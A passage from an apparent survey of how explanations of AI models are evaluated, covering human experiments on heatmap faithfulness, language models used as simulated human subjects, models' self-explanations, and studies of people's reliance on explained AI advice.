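The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive mainly because people within each group differed so much. By the sample size formula in the previous section, reliably detecting a 6.6-point drop with that much variation would take about 160 people per group, but Baer and colleagues had 51.

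They interpret the results as evidence of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors in the heatmap make no difference. The evidence for a threshold is thin. The estimated drops in accuracy from 100% to 85% overlap and from 85% to 70% are nearly the same size, which fits a steady decline equally well. Accuracy also had little room to fall further, because at 70% overlap people were only 4.4 points above chance, and another 10-point drop would have put them below it. The experiment does show that a large loss of faithfulness can remove nearly all the benefit of an explanation.

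It also shows that perfectly faithful heatmaps don't guarantee understanding. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the classifier's decisions, but many of the others stayed near chance, so few people scored close to the 69% average. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less faithful heatmaps mostly reduced the number of people who worked out the classifier at all.

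Baer and colleagues can't say why so many people failed with perfect heatmaps, but the task itself may explain some of the failures. People still had to discover that what mattered was the direction of the curve under the highlight, and they had no prior knowledge to help them. When asked what the classifier used, 23 people across the four groups described only the heatmap and not the curve, so they may not have understood what the highlighting was for. The random walk could also partly hide the added peak or valley, so a perfect score may have been impossible. Because every group saw a heatmap, we don't know whether the poor ones simply didn't help or distracted people from a pattern they might otherwise have found.

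### Predicting, stating the rule and feeling that one understands

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the classifier used. Two coders checked each answer against the true rule. The answer was correct for 14 of 51 people at 100% overlap, 17 of 51 at 85%, 4 of 50 at 70% and 2 of 48 at 55%. The share of correct answers did not fall from 100% to 85% overlap, although average accuracy did.

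People who could predict the model's decisions often could not state its rule, and vice versa. Of the 23 people who correctly predicted at least 80% of decisions with perfect heatmaps, 12 stated the rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. At 85% overlap, nine of the 17 people who stated the rule correctly predicted less than 80% of the decisions. Part of this mismatch is probably noise, since a short answer that mentioned "peaks" could count as correct, and an abstract pattern is hard to put into words. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar mismatch with photographs. Heatmaps helped people learn about some features that the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

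People's ratings of their own understanding were less informative than either ability. With perfect heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although the group as a whole did barely better than guessing.

Baer and colleagues also correlated accuracy with five ratings, including how helpful, detailed and complete the explanations seemed. With perfect heatmaps the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, and in the other groups most were close to zero. They suggest that ratings may be informative only when explanations are correct. A simpler reason for the two worst groups is that most of the differences in accuracy between people were due to luck, which ratings can't predict. If everyone guesses on 20 questions, luck alone produces a standard deviation in accuracy of about 0.11, and the actual figures were 0.131 and 0.125.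 The 85% group is better evidence against ratings, because its members really did differ in accuracy and most of the correlations were still near zero. With about 50 people per group, though, each correlation has a margin of error of nearly 0.3.

People's confidence also did not track their accuracy in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Fifty people looked at heatmaps and judged which of two concepts mattered more to an image classifier. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They reported high confidence about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

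### Comparing real methods on images

Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods that engineers use to explain models. In three tasks, people learned to predict the outputs of the husky classifier described earlier, a classifier that separated two families of leaves, and one that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The researchers measured usefulness over three sessions by dividing the accuracy of people who had studied explanations by that of people who had not.

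The best method changed with the task. On huskies, Grad-CAM scored 1.34 and plain gradients tied for last with 1.06. On leaves, plain gradients tied for first with 1.13 and Grad-CAM scored 1.10. No method significantly improved predictions on foxes. Colin and colleagues also compared usefulness with faithfulness, as measured by the deletion score, and found a weak relationship that was, if anything, negative.

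They attribute the failure on foxes to a limit of heatmaps, which show which parts of an image the classifier used but not which features of those parts mattered. If an ear is highlighted, you can't tell whether its length, shape or colour mattered. In support, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. That relationship was strong, but it comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. Still, it fits Baer and colleagues' results, in which many people never worked out what to look for even though a perfect heatmap marked the right place.

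Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople to judge whether an image classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw a heatmap or three similar training images. For Grad-CAM heatmaps of everyday photographs, the correlations between people's accuracy and three common scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. For Grad-CAM heatmaps of dog breeds, and for a second heatmap method on either kind of image, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

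Those three scores measure how well a heatmap overlaps a box that a person drew around the object, so they don't test faithfulness. People may also have paid little attention to what the heatmaps revealed about the classifier. On everyday photographs, they were right 72.6% of the time with Grad-CAM, 72.4% with no heatmap and 72.1% with a heatmap from a program that highlights the most striking object without using the classifier. Three similar training images raised accuracy to 76.1%. The correlations would probably have been low anyway, because as few as two people judged some of the heatmaps, and a success rate based on two answers is mostly noise.

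In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared computed scores, ratings and participants' abilities in one experiment. They gave 166 technology graduates heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. The graduates estimated how often a classifier was right about each of 12 kinds of object and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

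The three kinds of measurement gave conflicting results about which method was best. Guided backpropagation did best on four of seven computed scores, although its maps had barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. Grad-CAM helped people most, with their estimates off by 18 points on average, compared with 20 for guided backpropagation and 21 for LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods. None of the three methods helped much with single images, where people were wrong 37% to 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

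Kares and colleagues then checked whether people's estimates were better for objects whose heatmaps had better scores. They found 12 significant relationships, five in the expected direction and seven in the opposite one. For example, people did better with less stable heatmaps. This does not show that instability helps, because the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between the 12 kinds of object, so a few unusual objects could have produced results like these.

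### Why the image studies do not isolate faithfulness

All these image studies compared methods that differ in more than faithfulness. Grad-CAM produces smooth coloured patches, LIME cuts the image into pieces, and guided backpropagation traces edges. Kares and colleagues also displayed each method's maps differently, as is usual for these methods. The photograph was clearly visible behind the Grad-CAM maps, faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind the others, although everyone could see the original just above. If Grad-CAM helped people most, that may be because they could see which part of the photograph it highlighted.

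Even if faithfulness matters for understanding, a score may fail to track understanding if it measures faithfulness badly. As an earlier section explained, a deletion score depends on the replacement value and on how the classifier reacts to unfamiliar images, so a method with a better score is not necessarily more faithful. People can also often recognise the object in a photograph without any help, which hides the effect of a poor explanation.

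The image studies are therefore good evidence about the scores but only weak evidence about faithfulness itself. Choosing a heatmap method by its score would often have meant choosing one that helped people less. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) reached the same conclusion after comparing computed scores with perception experiments.

Baer and colleagues avoided these problems by using artificial curves, a simple rule and a single kind of error, which made their study less realistic. Real attribution methods make other errors, such as scattered noise, and nobody knows how a difference in deletion scores converts to a difference in overlap. The two best methods in a published comparison might therefore be as far apart as Baer's 100% and 85% groups, or much closer.

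### When prediction tests and ratings mislead about decisions

If the purpose of an explanation is to improve decisions, people's ability to predict the model is only a proxy for its success. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested how well that proxy works. They showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgements of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI judged 75% of the meals correctly. Each judgement came with an explanation, which was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

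In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people saw the AI's answer and gave their own. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation.

| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Accuracy of own decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of own decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
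| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |

An evaluator who saw only the prediction results would have rated the two explanations equally good. Asking the people making decisions which explanation they preferred would have favored the ingredient list, even though people went along with the AI's mistakes more often when they used it. The average accuracy of people's decisions would not have revealed this problem either, because it did not differ significantly between the two explanations. The problem appeared only when the researchers separated the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong.

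Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they can skip it when making their own decision. Participants found the ingredient lists more demanding when they were predicting, so those making decisions may have stopped checking the lists and trusted the AI's answer. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which may have made them pay attention. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction experiment.

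The two online experiments also differed in what information people had. People predicting the AI's answer knew the true fat content, while people making decisions saw the AI's answer instead, so we can't be sure that effort caused the reversal. But the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the mismatch itself looks reliable, at least for this task.

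### Whether faithfulness matters if it does not help

One argument for faithfulness scores is that an explanation should be true whether or not it helps anyone, because a persuasive false explanation does harm. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, people trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. Ratings would have favoured the misleading explanations, and a prediction test would have exposed them only if it included cases where the bias changed the output.

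People's approval can't replace a test of faithfulness either. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how someone who expects a network to recognise an object will accept a heatmap that highlights the object, even if the network relies on something else.

This reply is right about false explanations, but faithfulness alone isn't enough. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters is perfectly faithful but useless to a reader. Faithfulness also doesn't protect people from a model's errors. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give a wrong answer with an explanation that accurately reflects how it got there, and that people often find language models' explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

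*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if people who have seen it get better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. This makes faithfulness testable, but the result depends on who sees the explanation. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 23 of the 51 people shown a perfect heatmap could predict at least 80% of the model's decisions, and the other 28 could not. By this definition, the same heatmap would be faithful for some readers and not for others. It seems clearer to separate faithfulness from understanding, and to treat faithfulness as something people usually need in order to understand a model from an explanation, but which does not guarantee that they will.

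### When a proxy score is enough

Researchers can use a computed test to reject an explanation without testing it on people. If a heatmap stays the same when the model's weights change, it can't help anyone debug that model. A proxy score is also enough when the claim is only about the explanation and the model, such as that one method predicts the effect of removing words more accurately than another. Proxy scores are also a reasonable way to choose which of 20 early methods to try on people, though the most useful method may not have the best score.

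Any claim that people will understand a model better needs a test with people, or an earlier validation that closely matches the new case. The earlier work should have used the same kind of explanation, similar readers, a similar task and score differences of about the same size. For example, Baer and colleagues' results would justify preferring a heatmap with 100% overlap to one with 70%, but not to one with 85%, and only for educated laypeople reading curves. They don't apply to explanations in words. If the explanation is meant to support decisions, even a good prediction test is not enough, and the evaluator should also measure decisions, separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong.

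Ratings can show whether people will tolerate an explanation or want to use it, but none of these experiments supports using ratings to measure understanding.

A score that tracked understanding among older methods might also fail to do so for a new method that developers had tuned to do well on that score. Blurring a finished heatmap improved its ROAR result in most of the comparisons described earlier, although blurring adds no information about the model.

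## Using language models in place of human subjects

Human experiments are slow, and each one covers only a few explanations. An evaluator who wanted to compare 20 methods on five models, with two ways of displaying each explanation, would need 200 groups of people. Some researchers therefore use a simulator, a program that replaces the human subject and answers the same questions from the same information. They either train a small model on the contents of the explanations or prompt a general-purpose language model. A small model trained from scratch learns only from the data the experimenter provides, but a language model also has prior knowledge of the task, which can spoil the test.

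### Training a small model on the explanation

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, introduced a method they call SimEvals. It has three steps:

1. Write a set of questions with known answers. With each question, store exactly what a human subject would see, such as a loan file and its feature attributions.
2. Train a small model, the agent, to answer the questions from that information. Train a separate agent for each type of explanation, and one that gets no explanation.
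3. Test the agents on new questions and compare their accuracy.

If an agent does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains nothing that helps answer the question.

To check this against people, Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 80 online workers each, 20 per type of explanation. In one, subjects judged whether a model's output would rise if one input rose. In the other, they judged whether a model's training data contained a planted fault, in which the average age had replaced the age of some high earners. The explanations were LIME, SHAP (which divides a model's output among its inputs) and GAM (a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input).

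| Question | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Is there a fault in the data? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents correctly identified the explanations that helped people most. SHAP did badly on the first question because its contributions describe only the present value. The same limitation misled some of the credit interviewees. The agents also helped design the second experiment. Using SHAP, they detected the fault only 63.2% of the time from one data point but always from 1,000, so the researchers showed people scatter plots of 1,000 points.

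However, the agents' accuracy did not predict people's accuracy well, and small differences between agents did not hold for people. On the first question, the agent with SHAP scored 4.6 points higher than the agent with no explanation, while people with SHAP scored 7.2 points lower than people without it, though the difference between the groups of people could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to rely only on clear differences between agents, and to use those differences to choose which explanations to test on people.

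A third comparison, on forward simulation, is less convincing. Agents with LIME predicted a model's outputs perfectly after 100 training examples, but they saw LIME's explanations of the inputs they had to classify, which may have revealed the answers. Hase and Bansal hid those explanations from participants in the human study used for comparison. The human figures also match Hase and Bansal's income results for forward and counterfactual tests combined, not for forward simulation alone.

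### Prompting a language model

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models as simulators to test concept-based explanations. These split a classifier's internal activity into parts, called concepts, and describe each one, for example by the words that activate it most. For a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies, one concept might be "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". The test works as follows:

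1. Describe the task and the possible classes to the language model. In some versions, add a general explanation of which concepts count for or against each class.
2. Show it 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, with or without the concepts behind each output.
3. Show it 20 new texts with no explanations, and ask what the classifier would output for each.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of the same language model when it gets no explanations at all.

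The experimenters choose the texts so that the classifier is right on half of them. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of this test with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for about $7. At the rates in the earlier example, a single comparison between two groups of people would cost about £2,500.

Three of the five ways of extracting concepts scored better overall than no explanation, and two scored worse. Two other language models gave similar rankings. But when the simulator could see the real names of the classes, explanations made no significant difference, which suggested that the simulator was classifying the texts itself. Poché and colleagues therefore added versions of the test that replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and there the explanations clearly helped.

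They also acknowledged that nobody had shown that people would rank the methods the same way. Their main evidence for using language models as subjects was *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated one human study of explanations with seven language models. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but how closely they matched people depended on the model, how much it could remember and how much its answers varied.

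### When the simulator already knows the task

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché and a partly new team repeated the ConSim experiments with newer language models and more data. They used six datasets, including film reviews, news articles and biographies, and drew 50 random samples of texts for each task. The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as before. The team then extended the test to feature attributions and to rationales, which are justifications in ordinary sentences, here written by a separate language model.

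With the class names visible, explanations changed the scores very little. For three of the four simulators, concepts generally raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. Attributions gave a significant gain with one of these three, and rationales gave no reliable gain with any of them. The fourth and weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with every type of explanation.

The scores without explanations were more surprising. In one version, the simulator received only the task description, the class names and the text to classify. It saw no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behaviour, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Because half of the texts are ones that the classifier got wrong, the score is

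score = ½ × (agreement where the classifier is right + agreement where it is wrong).

A simulator that always gave the true label would agree with the classifier on all of the first half, which the classifier got right, and on none of the second, which it got wrong, so it would score 0.5. To score 0.7, its agreement rates on the two halves must add up to 1.4. Since the first rate can't exceed 1, the simulator must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors. If it agreed on only 90% of the texts that the classifier got right, it must have reproduced half of the errors.

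The simulator had no information about this classifier, so knowledge of the classifier can't explain those mistakes. Some texts probably mislead most readers, and some of the "true" labels may be doubtful. So balancing right and wrong cases, as Hase and Bansal did, is not enough when the subject and the model tend to make the same mistakes. A score of 0.7 would look like good evidence of understanding to anyone who hadn't run the version without explanations.

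On one set of film reviews, task knowledge had the opposite effect. The simulators judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. They gave the true label more than 90% of the time, even without examples or explanations, but agreed with the classifier on only 45% to 53% of the texts, about as often as the true labels did.

Even a bad explanation did little harm. When the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method's main concept for "dentist" was a list of words such as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", which supposedly counted against that class. Another method's main concept was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", but both methods had an average score of 0.712. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed generally lowered the scores.

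The team concludes that the simulators' predictions come mainly from their own knowledge of the task. The explanations may have contained little useful information, so this doesn't prove that the simulators failed to use them. Explanations helped most clearly on texts with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where that knowledge helps less. All four simulators were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so larger ones might make better use of explanations.

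### When hidden class names leak out

Hiding the class names should stop the simulator from classifying the texts itself, since it can't choose "surgeon" if the options are "Class_0" and "Class_1". To test this, the team created an explanation whose only concept for each class was the class's name, so it contained no information about how the classifier works. With the real names visible, the simulator scored 0.2 points higher with this explanation than with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

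When the class names were hidden, it beat every real concept method, scoring 2.2 points above the best of them, a sparse autoencoder, and 13.8 points above no explanation. This works because an explanation that links "Class_0" to "surgeon" reveals the hidden label, which lets the simulator go back to classifying the texts from its own knowledge.

This casts doubt on the gains in the original ConSim experiments. A real concept such as "Dentistry, teeth" reveals which class is "dentist" almost as well as the word itself, so some or all of a method's advantage may come from translating labels. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because synonyms and related words reveal them too.

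The team recommends including an explanation like this one as a baseline whenever class names are hidden. They also advise evaluators to test more cases where the model is wrong, since those depend more on the particular model, and to prefer new or difficult tasks that a language model can't solve from general knowledge. Evaluators should use several simulators, favour the better ones and report each one's results separately. They should also test enough random samples to get stable results, and report the size of each gain as well as its significance. Another option is to train the tested model to follow an unusual rule, such as calling every biography that mentions a city "surgeon". General knowledge would then be of little use, so a simulator would have to learn the rule to do well.

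### Whether language models' own explanations help to predict them

Language models can explain their answers in words, and several researchers have used simulators to test whether these explanations help to predict the model's other answers. The largest such test is in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which covers 18 models from five families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, all since overtaken by newer models. The researchers turned rows of data into questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. They paired each question with a similar one from the same dataset that differed in at most two details. Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer to the second question, before and after seeing its explanation of the first. The measure was

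normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the simulators' mistakes that the explanations removed. A rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% gives a normalised gain of one third.

Explanations from all 18 models improved the simulators' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. For ten of the models, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations left all five simulators with the wrong prediction.

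These gains don't show that the explanations reveal much about each model's own reasoning. The researchers replaced some explanations with ones written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3 models. In every family, the other model's explanations gave at least 88% of the benefit. The advantage of a model's own explanations was statistically significant, so they do seem to contain something specific to the model, but most of their value comes from reasons that any capable model might give for the same answer.

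The results are also less encouraging outside tables of data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, using five simulators that ranged from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. Neither tested model's explanations improved the simulators' predictions. After further training, the models' explanations made weak simulators more accurate but strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

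All of these results come from simulators. Hong and Roth ran the same kind of test on people and language models. GPT-4's explanations raised the accuracy of their 28 volunteers by only two points. In the full test, which also covered explanations from two other models, explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 31 points for a weaker simulator, GPT-3.5, and 15 points for a stronger one, GPT-4.1.

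Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The simulators could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. In one condition, GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had also written. When GPT-3.5 was given GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, the share of questions it attempted rose from 56.6% to 91.4%. Its overall accuracy rose by 33 points, from 47.6% to 80.7%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose by only four points. If it had guessed at random instead of declining, the overall gain would have been about 16 points. On follow-up questions of this type, people's accuracy rose from 46% to 47%.

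The simulator also matched people poorly on individual questions. When both answered the same question, their yes-or-no predictions agreed about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Comparing self-explanations with feature attributions

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares language models' own explanations with feature attributions on the same questions. Three small open models answered questions about short passages. GPT-5 mini, rather than people, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how much the explanations increased the percentage of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

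| Explanation shown to the simulator | Gain across the three models, in points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A short justification, written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The top attribution, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The word with the highest attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |

An explanation's form mattered more than whether the model had written it. A sentence chosen by an attribution method was more useful than the model's own short justification, and making an attribution more fluent removed most of its value.

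Part of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning may be label leakage, meaning that the reasoning gives away the answer. When the simulator used Llama 3's reasoning to predict the other two models, its average gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama 3 itself. Much of the reasoning was therefore information about the passage rather than about Llama 3. In the paper's example of a helpful explanation, the follow-up question is when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, and the reasoning includes the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. The simulator could take the answer straight from that remark. How much of the gain is leakage depends on how many cases are like this one.

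The researchers also trained small models to imitate the models being tested, with and without explanations in the training data. These trained simulators broadly agreed with the prompted one about step-by-step reasoning, but their agreement about attributions written in fixed wording was weak or negative. Whether the simulator is trained or prompted can therefore change which explanation looks best. A later section covers whether people can follow a model's written reasoning.

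### Calibrating a simulator on people

If a simulator predicts the model's outputs better with an explanation than without it, after controls for leakage, the explanation contains information about the model that some reader could use. This result doesn't show that a person would notice that information, understand it or have the patience to apply it. If the simulator does no better, that is weaker evidence that the explanation lacks useful information, because the simulator may have failed to use it or may already have predicted the outputs correctly without it.

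Simulators can still be useful for choosing between explanations if they rank them as people would. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests 14 language models that can also read images against five human studies of explanations, and works out when a simulator preserves the human ranking. A simple version of the condition compares errors. Suppose people average h₁ with one explanation and h₂ with another, and the simulator scores h₁ + e₁ and h₂ + e₂. It is certain to put the two in the right order if

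|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|.

A simulator that overestimates people by 20 points on every explanation will still rank the explanations correctly, but one whose error varies between explanations may not. In the first SimEvals experiment, the agent overestimated people by 30.3 points with LIME and by 11.7 with no explanation. Those errors differ by 18.6 points, less than the 20.8 points between the two groups of people, so the agent got the order right. With SHAP, the agent overestimated people by 23.5 points, 11.8 more than with no explanation. Those two groups of people differed by only 7.2 points, so the agent got their order wrong.

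To measure these errors, an evaluator needs a human sample. The people and the simulator should get the same questions, information and possible answers, so that neither can decline to answer when the other must guess. The test should include some explanations that the evaluator expects to help, one that only leaks the label, and a condition with no explanation. The evaluator should compare how much each explanation helps people and the simulator, separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. The evaluator should then check the simulator's ranking against the human ranking on a few explanations that weren't used to choose or adjust the simulator.

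With the figures used earlier, detecting a 10-point difference takes 46 people per group, so calibrating on four explanations would take 184. This is worthwhile only if the simulator then screens many more explanations of the same kind, for the same task and similar readers. The explanations it selects should still be tested with people. A new simulator also needs a new calibration, because *Beyond Proxy Metrics* finds that agreement with human results varies by both model and task.

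### Why a stronger simulator may be a worse substitute

A more capable language model follows instructions better, but it may resemble a human subject less. It often predicts well without an explanation, which leaves less room for improvement, so testing with it can underestimate how much an explanation would help people. This probably explains why Hong and Roth's stronger simulator gained only half as much from explanations as the weaker one.

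Testing with a language model can make an explanation seem more useful to people than it is, because the model can use information that people can't. The SimEvals agents were far simpler than a language model, yet with SHAP they detected the planted fault every time, while people did so about two thirds of the time. A strong language model could work through thousands of attributions or a long technical account that no loan officer would finish. As simulators improve, more explanations will pass these tests without being any easier for people to read.

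The advice in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* to favour better language models therefore has a drawback. Very weak simulators are unsuitable too, since Llama 3.1 8B did worse with explanations, perhaps because it couldn't handle the longer prompts. An evaluator with a human sample should choose the simulator whose gains are closest to people's, even if another predicts the model more accurately.

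## Testing explanations on the real task

Buçinca and colleagues found that tests of how well people predict a model's output can mislead about how well they make decisions with its help, so researchers also test explanations on the real task. They have tested three uses: making decisions with a model's advice, finding faults in a model, and auditing a model for aims its developers did not want.

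### Comparing people, the model and the two together

Suppose the lender wants to know whether loan officers make better decisions when its credit model explains its recommendations. The experiment needs four arms, all using the same files:

- officers working alone;
- the model working alone;
- officers who see the model's recommendation;
- officers who see the recommendation and an explanation.

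The experimenter assigns loan officers to the arms at random. Only the difference between officers who see the model's recommendation with an explanation and those who see the recommendation without one measures the effect of the explanation. Comparing explained recommendations with no advice at all would also include the effect of the recommendation itself. The experiment also tests the model alone, because if it beats every group of officers, the lender would get more correct decisions without them.

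Accuracy is the main outcome, but two other rates help explain it. Over-reliance is the share of the model's wrong recommendations that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of its right recommendations that they reject. In the invented example below, the model is right on 80 of 100 files, and officers working alone are right on 74.

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
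|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Files on which officers agree with the model | 78 | 86 |
| Under-reliance | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

Officers can only approve or refuse, so rejecting a wrong recommendation produces a correct decision. The explanation leads them to agree with the model on eight more files, but the model is wrong on four of those, so accuracy stays at 82%. A lender who measured only agreement would think the explanation had improved decisions.

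More generally, if the model is right in a share p of cases, then

change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b,

where a is the increase in the share of right recommendations that people follow, and b is the increase for wrong ones. Here that is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0 points. If officers reacted in the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, the explanation would add 2.5 points. With a model that was right 60% of the time, it would cost 5. An experimenter who reports only overall accuracy therefore reports a number that depends on how many of the model's mistakes happened to be in the test.

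An officer who follows a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone, so the error doesn't always mean that the model misled them. To check, experimenters can ask for an answer before showing any advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) extends this idea and reveals the prediction and the explanation in stages, which separates their effects within a single decision. People who have committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see it from the start, so the design suits workplaces where staff would also decide first.

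### Explanations compared with a confidence score

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They noticed that earlier studies had mostly used models far more accurate than the people using them. In one of those studies, people detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with an explained model, but the model alone reached 87%. Explanations could therefore appear to help just by making people defer to the model.

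Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test questions on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive, judging 50 book reviews the same way, and answering 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The model got 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the logic questions right. Some workers answered alone, some saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanation supported only the recommended answer, argued for the top two answers, or switched between these depending on the model's confidence. It was highlighted text for reviews and a short argument written by a researcher for logic questions. Each group had about 100 people after screening. Workers learned the right answer after each question and earned bonuses that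 they could not get by always following the model.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the model's recommendation and confidence raised that to 89%, which was also better than the model alone. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer gave 88%. The 95% interval for the explanation's effect, estimated from the spread of scores, runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about half a point, so the experiment nearly rules out any useful benefit on that task. Explanations also gave no significant gain over the recommendation and confidence on the other two tasks, and explanations that a person had selected did no better than automatic ones.

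On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the invented loan example. On book reviews, they instead raised accuracy on the model's mistakes by 5%. Most people working alone got the reviews behind those mistakes right, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers saw obvious mistakes and learned to distrust the model. This is a guess made after seeing the results, but it matters for test design because testing on easy mistakes can make an explanation look safe.

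Workers liked the explanations more than their own scores justified. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the human-selected explanations called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence.

A confidence score takes almost no effort to display, so the comparison arm should include one. An explanation that can't improve on the score isn't worth displaying, at least as an aid to accuracy.

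### What the averages show

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people made yes-or-no or similar choices. The paper measured effects with g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. People who had a model's advice with explanations outperformed people who had no help by 0.52, a moderate effect. They outperformed people who had the same kind of advice without explanations by 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16), in a comparison of 7,706 participants.

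Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on flaws such as unclear random assignment. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in the highest-risk studies, 0.11 in the middle group and 0.05 in the lowest-risk group, where it was not significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

If scores vary as they did on Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, a g of 0.09 is a difference of about half a percentage point. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,940 people in each of two groups, by the formula given earlier for prediction tests. Bansal and colleagues paid each worker an average of $3.35 on the review tasks, and at that rate the trial would cost about $13,000 before fees. A trial that large would not be feasible with doctors. A single trial with 100 people per arm can detect a g of about 0.4, so we should expect most trials to find no effect and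 a few to find effects that are partly due to chance.

After Haag removed five unusual results, the rest varied little more than they would by chance. This leaves limited room for the average to hide explanations that help a lot in some settings, among those researchers have tried so far.

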